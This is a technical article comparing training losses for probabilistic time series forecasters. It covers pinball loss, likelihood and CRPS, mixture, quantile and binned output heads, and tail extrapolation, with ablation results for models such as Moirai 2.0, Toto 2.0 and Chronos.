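Muon, an increasingly popular alternative to AdamW, treats a layer's weights as a matrix. It adjusts each update to have roughly equal strength in every direction of the matrix, and it keeps no running average of squared gradients. Khwaja and colleagues reason that Muon therefore removes the little adaptation that AdamW still had under pinball loss. They chose NorMuon, a variant that divides each row of the update, which corresponds to one neuron's weights, by a running average of that row's size. This restores adaptation for each neuron rather than each weight.

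The explanation is plausible but untested. Khwaja and colleagues call it "one possible explanation" for AdamW's weaker performance and publish no comparison of AdamW and Muon. Toto 2.0 still uses AdamW to train its output layer, which receives the pinball gradients most directly. Muon has also outperformed AdamW on smooth losses in language models, so its advantage may have little to do with quantile loss.

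Moirai 2.0 shows that AdamW and pinball loss can work together, at least in a small model. Liu and colleagues trained its 11-million-parameter version with AdamW for 100,000 steps and got a competitive forecaster. Their larger versions did worse. CRPS on GIFT-Eval was 0.516 at 11 million parameters, 0.525 at 87 million and 0.530 at 305 million. Toto 2.0, trained with NorMuon, improved with each increase in size on the same benchmark. The optimiser could explain this difference, but so could Toto 2.0's far larger training set, and Liu and colleagues suspect a shortage of data.

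### The Moirai 2.0 ablation

Unlike Datadog, Salesforce published a sequence of models in which one step replaces the distribution loss with quantile loss. The scores below are averages over GIFT-Eval's 97 tasks. MASE, the mean absolute scaled error, measures the error of the point forecast. MASE and CRPS are both relative to a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier, so a score of 0.85 means an error 15% smaller than the naive forecast's.

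| Model | Change from the previous row | MASE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai 1.0 small | (mixture head, NLL) | 0.946 | 0.65 |
| v0 | Decoder-only architecture | 0.929 | 0.647 |
| v1 | New training data | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| v2 | Quantile loss | 0.744 | 0.553 |
| v3 | Recursive quantile decoding | 0.736 | 0.533 |
| v4 | Random masking of the input | 0.772 | 0.56 |
| v5 | Several patches predicted at once | 0.739 | 0.527 |
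| Moirai 2.0 | Stronger output layer | 0.728 | 0.516 |

Models v1 and v2 share the same architecture and training data. Switching to quantile loss cut MASE by 12.5% and CRPS by 4.7%. The earlier switch to new data had cut MASE by 8.5% and CRPS by 10.3%, so the loss brought the largest improvement in point accuracy, while the data brought the largest improvement in the forecast distribution. The new data include the training portions of GIFT-Eval's own datasets, which may explain some of their effect.

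In Liu and colleagues' table, the decoder-only architecture and recursive decoding together account for 0.025 of the total fall of 0.218 in MASE and 0.023 of the fall of 0.134 in CRPS. The table therefore doesn't support their conclusion, which credits most of the gains to these two changes. Elsewhere they call quantile loss the largest single improvement, which is correct for MASE.

It makes sense that the point forecast gained most, because a quantile head trains its P50 directly on absolute error, which MASE measures, while a mixture head learns its median only indirectly, through the fitted density. Sampling noise explains little of the gap. If v1 drew 100 samples per step, as was typical for Moirai 1.0, the noise would have raised both scores by only about 1%, assuming roughly Gaussian outcomes.

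CRPS fell much less than MASE, which suggests that the outer quantiles improved less than the median. This matters for the claim about capacity planning because planners use P90, which probably improved less than the headline figure, though the table has no scores for individual quantile levels. CRPS may have fallen less partly because v2 still lacked the decoding method that carries uncertainty forward through a long forecast. Adding it in v3 cut CRPS by another 3.6% but MASE by only 1.1%. If that method counts as part of the switch to quantiles, the total CRPS reduction is 8.1%.

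The table gives one score per variant, without repeated runs, so the size of chance differences is unknown. The measured effects also depend on the order of the changes. Random masking raised CRPS by 0.027 in v4, as much as quantile loss had lowered it, but Liu and colleagues kept masking because it helped when combined with predicting several patches at once. A mixture head might likewise have done better in the final configuration than it did in v1.

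### Does the benchmark favour models trained on quantiles?

Benchmarks usually approximate CRPS by adding up the pinball losses at a few quantile levels and dividing by the sum of the absolute outcomes, a score known as weighted quantile loss. Cohen and colleagues did this on BOOM, following GIFT-Eval's protocol. Adler and colleagues explain that one reason for the approximation is that some models output only quantiles. If a model trains on the same levels that the benchmark scores, its training loss and its score are nearly the same formula, which gives it an advantage over a model trained by likelihood.

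Neither the Moirai 2.0 report nor the Toto 2.0 report states which quantile levels GIFT-Eval scores. If they are the nine deciles, both models were trained on exactly the levels being scored. Liu and colleagues present the alignment between quantile loss and CRPS as a strength of Moirai 2.0. Khwaja and colleagues went further and used MASE and CRPS on GIFT-Eval's validation data to choose Toto 2.0's settings.

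Simple cases suggest that the advantage is small. In Martin and colleagues' simulation of heavy-tailed returns, a Gaussian model had a CRPS 1.2% higher when fitted by log loss than when fitted by CRPS. In the earlier example of a server with quiet and volatile hours, the Gaussian fitted by NLL has an expected CRPS of 15.59, which is 1.0% higher than the 15.44 of the Gaussian fitted by CRPS. The true distribution scores 15.28. The choice of loss should matter even less with a mixture head, because a mixture can match the true distribution more closely.

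The gains in the Moirai ablation are several times larger, so a match between loss and metric probably isn't the whole explanation. A large network also differs from these examples because it can't fit every series perfectly, so the loss influences which series it fits best. NLL rewards the same proportional improvement equally on every series, whereas pinball loss rewards it more on erratic series. GIFT-Eval's geometric mean across tasks gives equal percentage improvements equal weight, which is closer to NLL than to pinball loss. Training on quantiles therefore matches the benchmark's formula within a task but not its weighting between tasks.

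Results from 2025 also show that a model can lead these benchmarks without training on quantiles. The two best models on BOOM had mixture heads. Toto 1.0 had a CRPS of 0.375 and the first Moirai 0.428, ahead of two models trained with pinball loss, Google's TimesFM 2.0 (0.447) and Amazon's Chronos-Bolt (0.451). Toto had the advantage of training on data from the same company's servers as the benchmark. It also led this group on GIFT-Eval, with 0.437, but the first Moirai, at 0.506, was behind both quantile models.

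A good weighted quantile loss doesn't guarantee calibrated probabilities. On a dataset of blood glucose readings, Adler and colleagues found that the classical ARIMA model had the lowest weighted quantile loss, 56.3 against 56.6 for TiRex, a foundation model with a quantile head. Yet ARIMA's stated probabilities were off by an average of 14 percentage points at the nine deciles, and TiRex's by 3. ARIMA's intervals were far too wide, but its central forecast was accurate, and the loss combines both in one number.

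The same study contains a small example of the confound. Adler and colleagues trained N-BEATS, an older neural forecaster, from scratch with either quantile loss or a Gaussian likelihood, and kept the version with the lower weighted quantile loss on the training data. They chose the quantile loss version on every dataset, which is unsurprising because it was trained to minimize the metric used for selection. The chosen models were still poorly calibrated, with average errors between 6 and 24 percentage points on the six real datasets.

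### Changing the head on a frozen model

In the best-controlled comparison, by Adler and colleagues, quantile, Student-t and mixture heads were about equally calibrated, and only Gaussian heads were clearly worse. They ran series made by blending real ones through five foundation models once, saved the internal values that each model would normally pass to its output head, and trained new heads on those values. The heads for a given model therefore had identical inputs and differed only in output format and loss.

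They also retrained a quantile head in this way as a check. It forecast as well as the original, so the retraining itself did not make the forecasts worse. The mixture head combined a Gaussian, a Student-t, a log-normal and a Laplace distribution.

All five models had learned their internal values with a quantile head, which should favour quantile heads, if anything, but the Student-t and mixture heads matched them. Khwaja and colleagues give calibration and stability as the two reasons why leading models now use quantile heads. The head swap doesn't support calibration as a reason, at least between P10 and P90, the only range in which it measured calibration.

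Because the experiment froze the models, it also can't show whether likelihood training would have produced equally good internal representations. The Moirai ablation addresses that question because it trained the whole network each time. The two results are compatible, since quantile loss may help a network learn even if a Student-t or mixture head fitted afterwards describes the uncertainty just as well. If so, a developer who needs a full density could pretrain with quantile loss and then fit a distribution head to the frozen network.

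Adler and colleagues suggest that foundation models avoid the overconfidence of image and text models because they train on a loss that rewards calibration. Their head swap shows that pinball loss isn't the only loss that does this, since they trained the Student-t and mixture heads with NLL.

### Mixture heads on financial returns

Single Gaussians also did worse than mixtures in networks trained from scratch. He and Zhang (2026), in *Heads, Not Backbones*, forecast monthly S&P 500 returns from 1871 to 2023, in which large gains and losses are much more frequent than a Gaussian would imply. They combined four network designs with three heads: a point forecast, a single Gaussian and a mixture of four Gaussians. They retrained every combination at five successive dates with three random seeds and tested it on the months that followed. To score the point forecasts as distributions, they added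 Gaussian noise with the spread of the training errors.

Compared with a baseline point forecaster, average CRPS was 0.1% worse for the point heads, 1.2% better for the Gaussian heads and 3.6% better for the mixtures. The mixture beat the single Gaussian in all 16 combinations of network and forecast horizon, and the difference was statistically significant in 12. The gap was far larger on daily values of the VIX, an index of expected share-price volatility that jumps during crises. On that series, the Gaussian heads were 24.4% worse than the baseline and the mixtures were 3.8% better. On Treasury yields, all three heads were worse than the baseline on average, the mixture by the smallest margin.

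The choice of head made no detectable difference to the squared error of the point forecasts, whereas in the Moirai ablation the point forecast improved the most. Monthly returns are almost unpredictable, so there is little room to improve point accuracy. Also, pinball loss at the median targets absolute error, which MASE is based on, rather than squared error.

The mixture's advantage reversed at the one-month horizon when He and Zhang attached the same three heads to GARCH, a classical model of changing volatility. GARCH beat the baseline by 17.0% with a point head and by 12.9% with a mixture, while the best neural network beat it by 6.4%. A flexible distribution shape seems to help less when the model already predicts the distribution's width well.

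Mixtures did better than a single Gaussian in these results, but they weren't compared with quantiles because none of the networks had a quantile head. Nine quantiles can also describe a lopsided or spiky distribution, so they might have achieved much of the same gain. In the tail, the mixture's pinball loss one month ahead was 8.9% lower than the point head's at the 0.05 level but 7.2% higher at the 0.01 level. He and Zhang attribute the higher loss to the thin tails of the mixture's Gaussian components.

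### What the comparisons reveal about training stability

A direct test of stability would train the same network from random weights with each head, on the same data, at several sizes and with several seeds, and count the runs that fail. None of the published comparisons does this. Accuracy tables can't replace such a test, because a run that diverges usually has no score to report. The Toto 1.0 ablation took the best checkpoint from each run, so a variant that broke down late in training could still have kept a good result. In the head swap, the large networks weren't trained.

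The studies report scattered failures, most of them involving likelihood. Besides the failures of the two Toto mixtures, Adler and colleagues had to replace the negative binomial component of their mixture head with a Laplace because of convergence problems. The rest of the network was frozen, so the head alone can cause such problems.

The most detailed record is for PatchTST, a network that reads a series in patches, as Toto and Moirai do. With a point head, it stayed within 1% of He and Zhang's baseline. With a Gaussian head, its average error on one-day-ahead forecasts of daily S&P 500 returns was 0.025, about three times that of the other networks. With the mixture head, its CRPS was 65% worse than the baseline. He and Zhang attribute these failures to an incompatibility between patches and predicted scales. They left PatchTST out of their main comparison, so their averages for distribution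 heads cover only networks on which those heads worked. Failure isn't inevitable, since the other four networks did train with NLL across five dates and three seeds.

Quantile training also needed safeguards. Moirai 2.0 normalises each training series by the mean and standard deviation of its first 30%. If the series later moves far from that range, its normalised values become very large. Liu and colleagues warn that this could cause significant instability, so they removed such series from the training data. The pinball loss bounds the gradient on the forecast but does not limit the size of the values flowing through the network.

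Toto 2.0 clips its gradients during training and afterwards limits each forecast quantile to the range of the observed history, extended on both sides by 10,000 times the current scale. This limit is sensible because the model reverses an arcsinh transformation to produce its forecasts, which turns an output of 10 into about 11,000 scale units.

The two companies' decisions are also not independent evidence, because Chenghao Liu and Gerald Woo worked on both Moirai and Toto 2.0 and may have brought the same experience with mixture heads to both. Their experience agrees with the mathematics of collapsing scales and is a good reason to expect trouble from a large mixture head without safeguards. No one has measured how often one with good safeguards would fail.

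## Can a full distribution be trained without likelihood?

When Salesforce and Datadog replaced mixture heads with quantile heads, each company changed both the form of the output and the loss, but these can be chosen separately. A network that outputs the mean and scale of a Gaussian can learn them by minimising CRPS, and a network that outputs a quantile can learn it by maximising a likelihood. A head that assigns a probability to each of many narrow bins also works with either kind of loss.

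| Output | Likelihood | Pinball loss or CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution parameters | Moirai 1.0, Toto 1.0 | Many weather forecasting models |
| Quantiles | Asymmetric Laplace with a learned scale | Moirai 2.0, Toto 2.0 |
| Bin probabilities | The original Chronos | CRPS summed over bin edges |

Only a comparison within a row isolates the effect of the loss.

### The CRPS of a Gaussian

Besides the two integrals given earlier, CRPS has a third form, E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|, where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance from the forecast to the outcome. The second is a credit for spread, without which the best forecast would be a single value. *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026) works out both terms for a Gaussian, which gives

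CRPS = σ [ z (2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ]

Here z = (y − μ)/σ, and Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution function and density of the standard normal. The derivatives are short:

∂CRPS/∂μ = 1 − 2Φ(z)

∂CRPS/∂σ = 2φ(z) − 1/√π

The derivative with respect to the mean lies between −1 and 1 because Φ is a probability. The derivative with respect to σ is 0.23 when the outcome equals the mean and approaches −0.56 as the outcome moves away from it. Many networks output log σ, which multiplies the σ derivative by σ. The table compares the two losses for networks that output log σ.

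| Miss and scale | Pull on the mean, NLL | Pull on the mean, CRPS | Log-scale gradient, NLL | Log-scale gradient, CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss 0, scale 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.23 |
| Miss 1, scale 1 | 1 | 0.68 | 0 | −0.08 |
| Miss 10, scale 1 | 10 | 1.0 | −99 | −0.56 |
| Miss 1, scale 0.01 | 10,000 | 1.0 | −9,999 | −0.006 |

A Gaussian head can therefore have bounded gradients and resist outliers. In the earlier example, 2% of a server's readings were spikes at 1,000 requests per second, and the Gaussian fitted by NLL had a P90 of 280. The Gaussian that minimises CRPS on the same data has a mean of 100.4, a scale of 10.4 and a P90 of 113.7, almost the same as the 113.9 from pinball loss. Its scale stays finite until spikes make up about 24% of the readings. However, its P99 is 125 and the Student-t's is 138, so neither reflects the spikes.

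CRPS also changes how a scale collapses. If the network has memorised a reading, the loss is 0.23σ, so shrinking the scale still lowers it, but never below zero. Cutting the scale from 0.01 to zero lowers CRPS by only 0.002, whereas each tenfold cut lowers NLL by 2.3. The drawback, shown in the last row of the table, is that a collapsed scale receives almost no push to recover, so the forecast can stay overconfident without any visible instability.

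A wide forecast weakens the correction to the mean less than it does under NLL. When the error r is small relative to the scale σ, the correction is about 0.8 r/σ, compared with r/σ² for NLL. β-NLL has the same dependence on σ at its recommended setting.

When the outcomes are Gaussian, this robustness comes with little loss of precision. For a large sample of n readings, the P90 from a minimum-CRPS fit has a variance of about 2.1σ²/n, compared with 1.8σ²/n for likelihood and 2.9σ²/n for pinball loss. Quantile regression is less precise mostly because it doesn't assume a shape for the distribution.

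### What CRPS costs to compute

*End-to-End Probabilistic Framework for Learning with Hard Constraints* (2025) lists closed forms for several other families, including the logistic, Student-t, gamma and beta. A mixture of Gaussians also has a closed form, but it needs a term for every pair of components. With 24 components, that is 300 terms per reading, compared with 24 for the likelihood.

The CRPS has no simple formula for some useful families of distributions. *Six-hourly Probabilistic Precipitation Forecasts Created From Hourly Probabilities* (2026) describes rainfall by a probability of no rain plus a mixture of three gamma distributions. It trains with NLL because the CRPS would need numerical integration or sampling for every training example. It also caps the loss of each reading at 100 to stop extreme readings from dominating. Readings whose loss exceeds the cap contribute no gradient,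 so the network learns nothing from its worst misses.

The general alternative is to train on samples. The CRPS form E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′| needs only draws from the model, so it can train networks that have no density formula. *Variational Augmented Invertible Koopman Autoencoder for probabilistic time series forecasting* (2026) cites several recent atmospheric models trained this way and attributes part of CRPS's growing popularity to the known training problems of NLL.

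Likelihood still has an advantage when a forecast must describe several outcomes jointly, such as demand in consecutive hours. According to *Scoring rule nets*, no alternative to maximum likelihood is widely accepted for such forecasts. The best-studied alternative, the energy score, extends CRPS to several variables, but it has no closed form and is not very sensitive to the correlation between them.

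### Weather forecasts fitted both ways

Meteorologists have long compared the two losses. Weather services run a numerical model many times from slightly different starting conditions. The spread of the resulting forecasts, called an ensemble, is usually too narrow, so a statistical model converts them into a calibrated distribution. Fitting this model by minimizing CRPS became popular after Tilmann Gneiting and co-workers found in 2005 that likelihood made Gaussian forecasts too wide.

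Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues (2018), in *Estimation Methods for Nonhomogeneous Regression Models*, tested whether the loss was the cause. They used 581,076 temperature forecasts for 11 places in central Europe, up to four days ahead, and fitted a separate regression for each place and lead time, 311 in all. Each regression predicted the mean from the ensemble's mean and the scale from the ensemble's spread. They fitted Gaussian, logistic and Student-t versions with both losses and tested them on held-out data.

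At an Alpine site, a Gaussian fitted with CRPS gave narrower 90% intervals at every lead time than one fitted with likelihood. At some lead times, neither fit was calibrated. The likelihood fit was too wide in the middle and its intervals contained too many outcomes, while the CRPS fit was too thin in the tails and its intervals contained too few. With a Student-t distribution, the two fits nearly coincided and both were much better calibrated.

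The Student-t usually scored better than the Gaussian under either training loss. Its CRPS was lower in 80% of the 311 cases when both were fitted by CRPS, and in 86% when both were fitted by likelihood. Its NLL was lower in 93% and 97% of cases, respectively.

Gebetsberger and colleagues confirmed this explanation with a simulation. They drew 5,000 outcomes from a logistic distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian, and repeated this 1,000 times. Gaussian models fitted by likelihood predicted wider distributions than those fitted by CRPS. Logistic models recovered the true coefficients with both losses, slightly more precisely with likelihood. If the same model fitted by CRPS and by likelihood gives clearly different widths, the assumed family is probably wrong.

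Training on likelihood can also do as well or better on CRPS itself. Jobst (2024), in *Gradient-Boosted Mixture Regression Models for Postprocessing Ensemble Weather Forecasts*, fitted four models to five years of day-ahead temperatures at 280 German stations and tested them on data from 2020. Two of the models used gradient boosting, which builds the model in small steps and selects useful inputs from a list of 24. The table gives the scores in degrees Celsius and the width of the interval that should contain 96% of outcomes.

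| Model | CRPS, likelihood fit | CRPS, CRPS fit | Width, likelihood fit | Width, CRPS fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian | 0.74 | 0.73 | 6.06 | 5.45 |
| Mixture of two Gaussians | 0.72 | 0.72 | 6.51 | 6.07 |
| One Gaussian, boosted | 0.71 | 0.76 | 5.72 | 7.42 |
| Mixture, boosted | 0.69 | 0.70 | 5.99 | 6.11 |

The likelihood fits were also better calibrated for nearly every model. Most CRPS differences are smaller than their standard errors of 0.02 to 0.03. The exception is the boosted single Gaussian, which did worse when trained on CRPS and predicted much wider distributions. Its boosting steps are proportional to the gradient and stop after at most 2,000 rounds, so with the smaller gradients of CRPS, training may have ended before the scale was fully fitted. Bounded gradients prevent exploding updates but can slow training.

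*Forecast verification for extreme value distributions* (2012) fitted an extreme-value distribution to peak winds by minimizing the CRPS and by maximizing the likelihood, and the estimates differed by less than two standard errors. The CRPS changed less than the likelihood as the shape parameter varied, so it is less informative about how heavy the tail is.

CRPS also changes little when the predicted width is slightly wrong. Baran and Mihalina (2026, *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts*) trained Gaussian networks by CRPS on temperatures at 122 European stations, then added a penalty on the width of the predicted interval. The intervals became 8.2% to 12.5% narrower with no loss in average CRPS. They hoped the penalty would push the network towards a more accurate mean, and the point forecasts did improve slightly. But an unchanged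 CRPS is weak evidence that the narrower intervals are right. Making a perfect Gaussian forecast 10% narrower raises its expected CRPS by only 0.3%, while the coverage of a 96% interval falls to about 94%. The penalised loss is improper for the same reason as the squared error plus variance discussed earlier.

### Pinball loss with a learned scale

The reverse combination, quantiles trained by likelihood, shows where collapse comes from. The density of the asymmetric Laplace distribution, which turns pinball loss into an NLL when its scale s is fixed, is

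f(y) = (τ(1 − τ)/s) exp(−L_τ(y, q)/s)

and its NLL is

log s + L_τ(y, q)/s − log(τ(1 − τ))

If the network outputs s as well as q, the s that minimises the NLL for a single reading is that reading's pinball loss, L_τ. The NLL is then log L_τ plus a constant, which has no lower limit as the forecast approaches the reading, so a network that memorises its training data can again shrink s towards zero. When a P90 forecast is too low, the gradient with respect to q has magnitude 0.9/s, which is 90 when s is 0.01.

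Learning the scale gives readings from noisy periods less weight, much as a Gaussian NLL does, and with unlimited data q is still the correct quantile. But the rest of the distribution is unreliable. For Gaussian demand with mean 100 and scale 20, the asymmetric Laplace fitted at τ = 0.9 has the correct P90 of 125.6, but its P99 is 135 instead of 147 and its P10 is 49 instead of 74. A model that outputs nine deciles would need nine such distributions for the same outcome, and they would contradict each other. The equivalence is useful for understanding the gradients but doesn't turn a set of quantiles into a density.

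### Learning the whole quantile function

Some output heads model the full quantile function Q(τ), which gives the quantile at any level τ, instead of a fixed set of quantiles. Training minimizes the quantile form of CRPS, which is the integral of the pinball loss over all levels.

One way is a spline, a curve made of joined pieces. In the simplest version, the network outputs a starting value and the slopes of several straight segments that together cover the levels from 0 to 1. If every slope is zero or positive, the quantiles cannot cross. The loss has an exact formula. The program finds the level τ* at which the curve passes through the outcome y, and the integral splits there:

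CRPS = 2 ∫₀^τ* τ (y − Q(τ)) dτ + 2 ∫_τ*¹ (1 − τ)(Q(τ) − y) dτ

On each straight segment the integrand is a quadratic in τ, so the integral is a simple polynomial.

A spline can represent a lopsided or two-peaked distribution without a choice of family. It can also represent the server that is idle half the time, because a flat segment at zero, covering the levels up to 0.5, means a 50% chance of exactly zero demand. CRPS gives only a limited reward for this segment, but NLL would become infinitely good, since the density of a spline forecast is 1 divided by the slope. The main weakness is at the ends. The highest quantile of a straight-line spline is finite, so the forecast gives zero probability to anything above it, and the network learns where the last segment should end only from the few readings that fall on it.

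An implicit quantile network takes the recent history and a quantile level τ as inputs and outputs the τ-quantile. At each training step, the program draws a random τ between 0 and 1 for each reading and applies the pinball loss at that level. Averaged over many draws, this loss is half the CRPS. Gouttes, Rasul and colleagues built a time series forecaster this way. The user can later request P95 or P97 without retraining, and feeding in random levels produces samples from the forecast distribution.

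This flexibility has drawbacks. Sampling levels at random adds noise to the gradient. Unless the designer restricts the network, its output may not rise with τ, so quantiles can cross as they do in an ordinary quantile head. Only one draw in a hundred lies above 0.99, so the network gets little training near P99, even though it can output a forecast for that level.

### Probabilities for bins

The original Chronos, Amazon's first time series foundation model, treats forecasting as classification. It divides each series by its mean absolute value and assigns each scaled value to one of 4,094 bins between −15 and 15, each about 0.0073 wide (Chernov, 2024, *Fine-Tuning a Time Series Foundation Model with Wasserstein Loss*). The network outputs a probability for every bin, and training minimises the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the bin containing the outcome.

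Cross-entropy over bins is a likelihood loss, but it can't fall below zero because a probability can't exceed 1. If we spread the probability evenly over a bin of width 0.0073, the density is at most about 136, so the NLL is never below −4.9. For the idle server, the best the network can do is give the zero bin a probability of 0.5. The network computes a raw score for each bin, then converts the scores to probabilities. The gradient with respect to a raw score is the predicted probability minus 1 for the correct bin and the predicted probability for the others, so it always lies between −1 and 1.

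The bins assume no shape, so the head can learn skewed distributions and separate peaks. With enough data, it gives the same quantiles as pinball loss at every level, including the P99 of 1,000 for the server with spikes. However, the bins have a fixed range and resolution. If a server has averaged 100 requests per second, the bins are 0.73 wide and the highest possible forecast is 1,500, so a surge to 10,000 counts as 1,500 in training. For a disk that holds 500 GB and gains 1 GB a day, each bin is 3.7 GB wide, so one bin can cover more than three days of growth.

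Cross-entropy also ignores the order of the bins. It penalises probability placed next to the correct bin as much as probability placed thousands of bins away. Chernov tried to correct this by fine-tuning the small Chronos model on 22 datasets with a Wasserstein loss, which penalises each unit of probability according to its distance from the outcome. Compared with cross-entropy fine-tuning, the point forecasts improved on 19 datasets, but the weighted quantile loss got worse on 18. On the M5 retail data, the weighted quantile loss rose from 0.582 to 0.698.

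The Wasserstein-1 distance from a forecast to a single observed value y is E|X − y|, which is CRPS without the term that rewards spread. The forecast that minimises it puts all the probability on the median, which explains why Chernov found that the fine-tuned forecasts were much too sharp. Restoring the spread term gives a proper loss that still depends on how far the forecast is from the observed value. For bins, this loss is the sum over bin edges of the bin width times the squared difference between the predicted cumulative probability and 0 (for edges below the observed value) or 1 (for edges above it). *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (2026) trains on this kind of loss by picking one edge at random at each step. It proves that computing the gradient directly from the cumulative probability is never noisier than estimating it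 from sampled outputs.

Ordinal cross-entropy is closely related, but applies a logarithmic penalty at each edge instead of a squared one. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond MSE*, illustrate how it differs from ordinary cross-entropy with three ordered bins whose true probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Ordinary cross-entropy gives a lower loss to a forecast of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 than to one of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, although the first puts half the probability at the wrong end. Ordinal cross-entropy gives the second forecast the lower loss. Their forecaster beat five others on seven public datasets, but they scored only its point forecasts, so the result doesn't show that its probabilities were better.

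A flexible output does not guarantee a good distribution. *ProbTS* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) compared early foundation models, including Chronos (binned output) and the first Moirai (mixture output), and concluded that such models may struggle on data with complex distributions. Chronos also forecasts one step at a time, feeding each sampled value back in as input. Chernov followed the usual Chronos procedure of estimating quantiles from 20 sample paths, which adds more sampling noise than the 100 draws typical of the first Moirai. Amazon's later Chronos-Bolt avoids that noise by outputting quantiles directly.

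## Which approach predicts the far tail better?

A forecast of the P99 or P99.9 can come from a model trained with pinball loss at that level, from a fitted distribution, or from extrapolating lower quantiles. Pinball loss needs many readings beyond the quantile. A fitted distribution needs far fewer, but its tail depends on the chosen family. In the published tests, decile-style models did badly in the tail when they used their highest predicted quantile for every level above it, and much better when they used a simple extrapolation rule.

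### How much data a direct estimate needs

Take n independent readings from a distribution with density f and true τ-quantile Q. The share of readings below Q varies between samples with variance τ(1 − τ)/n. Dividing by f(Q)² converts this error in probability into an error in value, so the quantile that minimises pinball loss has variance

τ(1 − τ) / (n f(Q)²)

Maximum likelihood for a Gaussian computes the same quantile as μ + zσ, where z is the quantile of the standard normal. The estimated mean has variance σ²/n, the estimated scale has variance of about σ²/(2n), and their errors are independent, so the variance is

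(1 + z²/2) σ²/n

The table gives both variances in units of σ²/n. Their ratio is how many times as much Gaussian data pinball loss needs for the same precision.

| Quantile | Pinball loss | Gaussian likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| P50 | 1.57 | 1.00 | 1.6 |
| P90 | 2.92 | 1.82 | 1.6 |
| P99 | 13.9 | 3.71 | 3.8 |
| P99.9 | 88.1 | 5.77 | 15 |

The ratio grows because the density in a Gaussian's tail shrinks almost as fast as the probability beyond it. The precision of the direct estimate therefore depends on the number of readings above the quantile. Of 10,000 hourly readings (about 14 months), only about ten lie above the P99.9. With a scale of 20 requests per second, the standard error of the P99.9 is then 1.9 requests per second for pinball loss and 0.5 for likelihood.

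There is even less data for estimating the tail at a particular hour. If demand depends on the hour of the day and on whether it is a weekend, the 10,000 readings fall into 48 groups of about 200 on average, and each group has about two readings above its P99. A foundation model can learn from trillions of readings what tails usually look like, but it still has to estimate the tail of a new series from its recent history, and 512 past readings contain about five above their P99.

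### What a wrong family costs

The Gaussian's advantage disappears when the data have heavier tails. Suppose outcomes follow a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. With unlimited data, the Gaussian that minimises NLL also has mean 0 and variance 1, but its quantiles are wrong almost everywhere.

| | P75 | P90 | P99 | P99.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
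| True quantile | 0.44 | 0.95 | 2.62 | 5.90 |
| Fitted Gaussian | 0.67 | 1.28 | 2.33 | 3.09 |
| Share of outcomes above the Gaussian's forecast | 16.4% | 5.7% | 1.4% | 0.64% |

The Gaussian is too wide up to about P98 and too narrow beyond it. For a server with mean demand of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the Gaussian puts P90 at 126 and P99.9 at 162, while the true values are 119 and 218. Demand exceeds the Gaussian P99.9 six times as often as it should. Tests that stop at the deciles show only the excess width, which looks cautious. The Gaussian heads that were too wide at the deciles in the head-swap experiment may therefore have been too narrow at P99.

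Pinball loss has no such bias, but heavy tails also make its estimates noisier. On these data, its P99 estimate has a standard error of about 9.7/√n, which falls to the size of the Gaussian's bias, 0.29, at about 1,100 readings. With many more readings, the pinball estimate is usually closer to the true P99.

A Student-t fitted by likelihood does better than either. The variance of its P99 estimate is about 7.4/n if the three degrees of freedom are known and about 30/n if they must be estimated, compared with 94/n for pinball loss. Most of the saving in data therefore comes from knowing the shape of the tail in advance, which a forecaster rarely does.

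### What a decile head can say about P99

A nine-decile loss gives no training signal beyond P90, so the output of a decile head implies only that the P99 is at least as high as the P90. Software that receives a request for a P99 has to apply a rule. Flat extrapolation returns the highest trained quantile, so the P99 equals the P90. An exponential tail instead assumes that the chance of exceeding a value shrinks by a constant factor for each additional unit. When the two highest trained levels are 0.75 and 0.9, this gives

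Q(τ) = Q(0.9) + β log(0.1/(1 − τ)), with β = (Q(0.9) − Q(0.75)) / log 2.5

The P99 is then the P90 plus 2.5 times the distance between the P75 and the P90. For Gaussian demand with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, the rule gives a P99 of 156, and the true value is 147. For Student-t demand with the same mean and standard deviation and three degrees of freedom, it gives 144 against a true 152. The rule adds the assumption of an exponential tail after training, so it overshoots when the real tail is lighter and undershoots when it is heavier. It also can't predict a separate cluster of extreme values. For the server with 2% spikes at 1,000, it gives a P99 of 131.

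### How the rules performed in t0

*t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of the choice of rule. Its model, t0-alpha, is a 102-million-parameter foundation model that outputs the 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 quantiles. The training loss approximates CRPS by weighting each level by the range around it. The P90 has a weight of 0.175 and represents every level from 0.825 to 1, so the model is never trained to predict quantiles above the P90.

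The released software extrapolates flatly beyond the outermost quantile levels. Meyer and colleagues compared this with exponential tails fitted through the two outermost levels on each side, which required no retraining. The table shows the share of outcomes at or below the forecast, pooled over all 97 GIFT-Eval tasks.

| Requested level | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
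| Flat extrapolation | 0.109 | 0.109 | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| Exponential tails | 0.016 | 0.054 | 0.948 | 0.975 | 0.984 |

With flat extrapolation, 10.7% of outcomes exceeded the forecast P99, instead of 1%. Exponential tails cut this to 1.6% and lowered the normalised pinball loss from 0.164 to 0.088 at level 0.99 and from 0.110 to 0.064 at level 0.01. These gains are roughly what theory predicts, since for a Gaussian outcome, forecasting the P90 in place of the P99 multiplies the expected loss at level 0.99 by 2.3.

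Outcomes still exceed the P99 too often, possibly because real tails are heavier than exponential, although errors in the trained quantiles also contribute. Meyer and colleagues expect that learning a tail parameter, instead of fixing it from two quantiles, would remove most of this excess.

They also compared t0-alpha with three other models on 12 of the tasks, chosen to cover all seven of the benchmark's domains. Chronos-2, Amazon's latest Chronos model, is trained on 21 quantile levels that include 0.01 and 0.99. TiRex outputs nine deciles and uses the lowest and highest for quantiles further into the tails. For Toto 1.0, they drew 256 samples from its Student-t mixture and took the quantiles of the samples.

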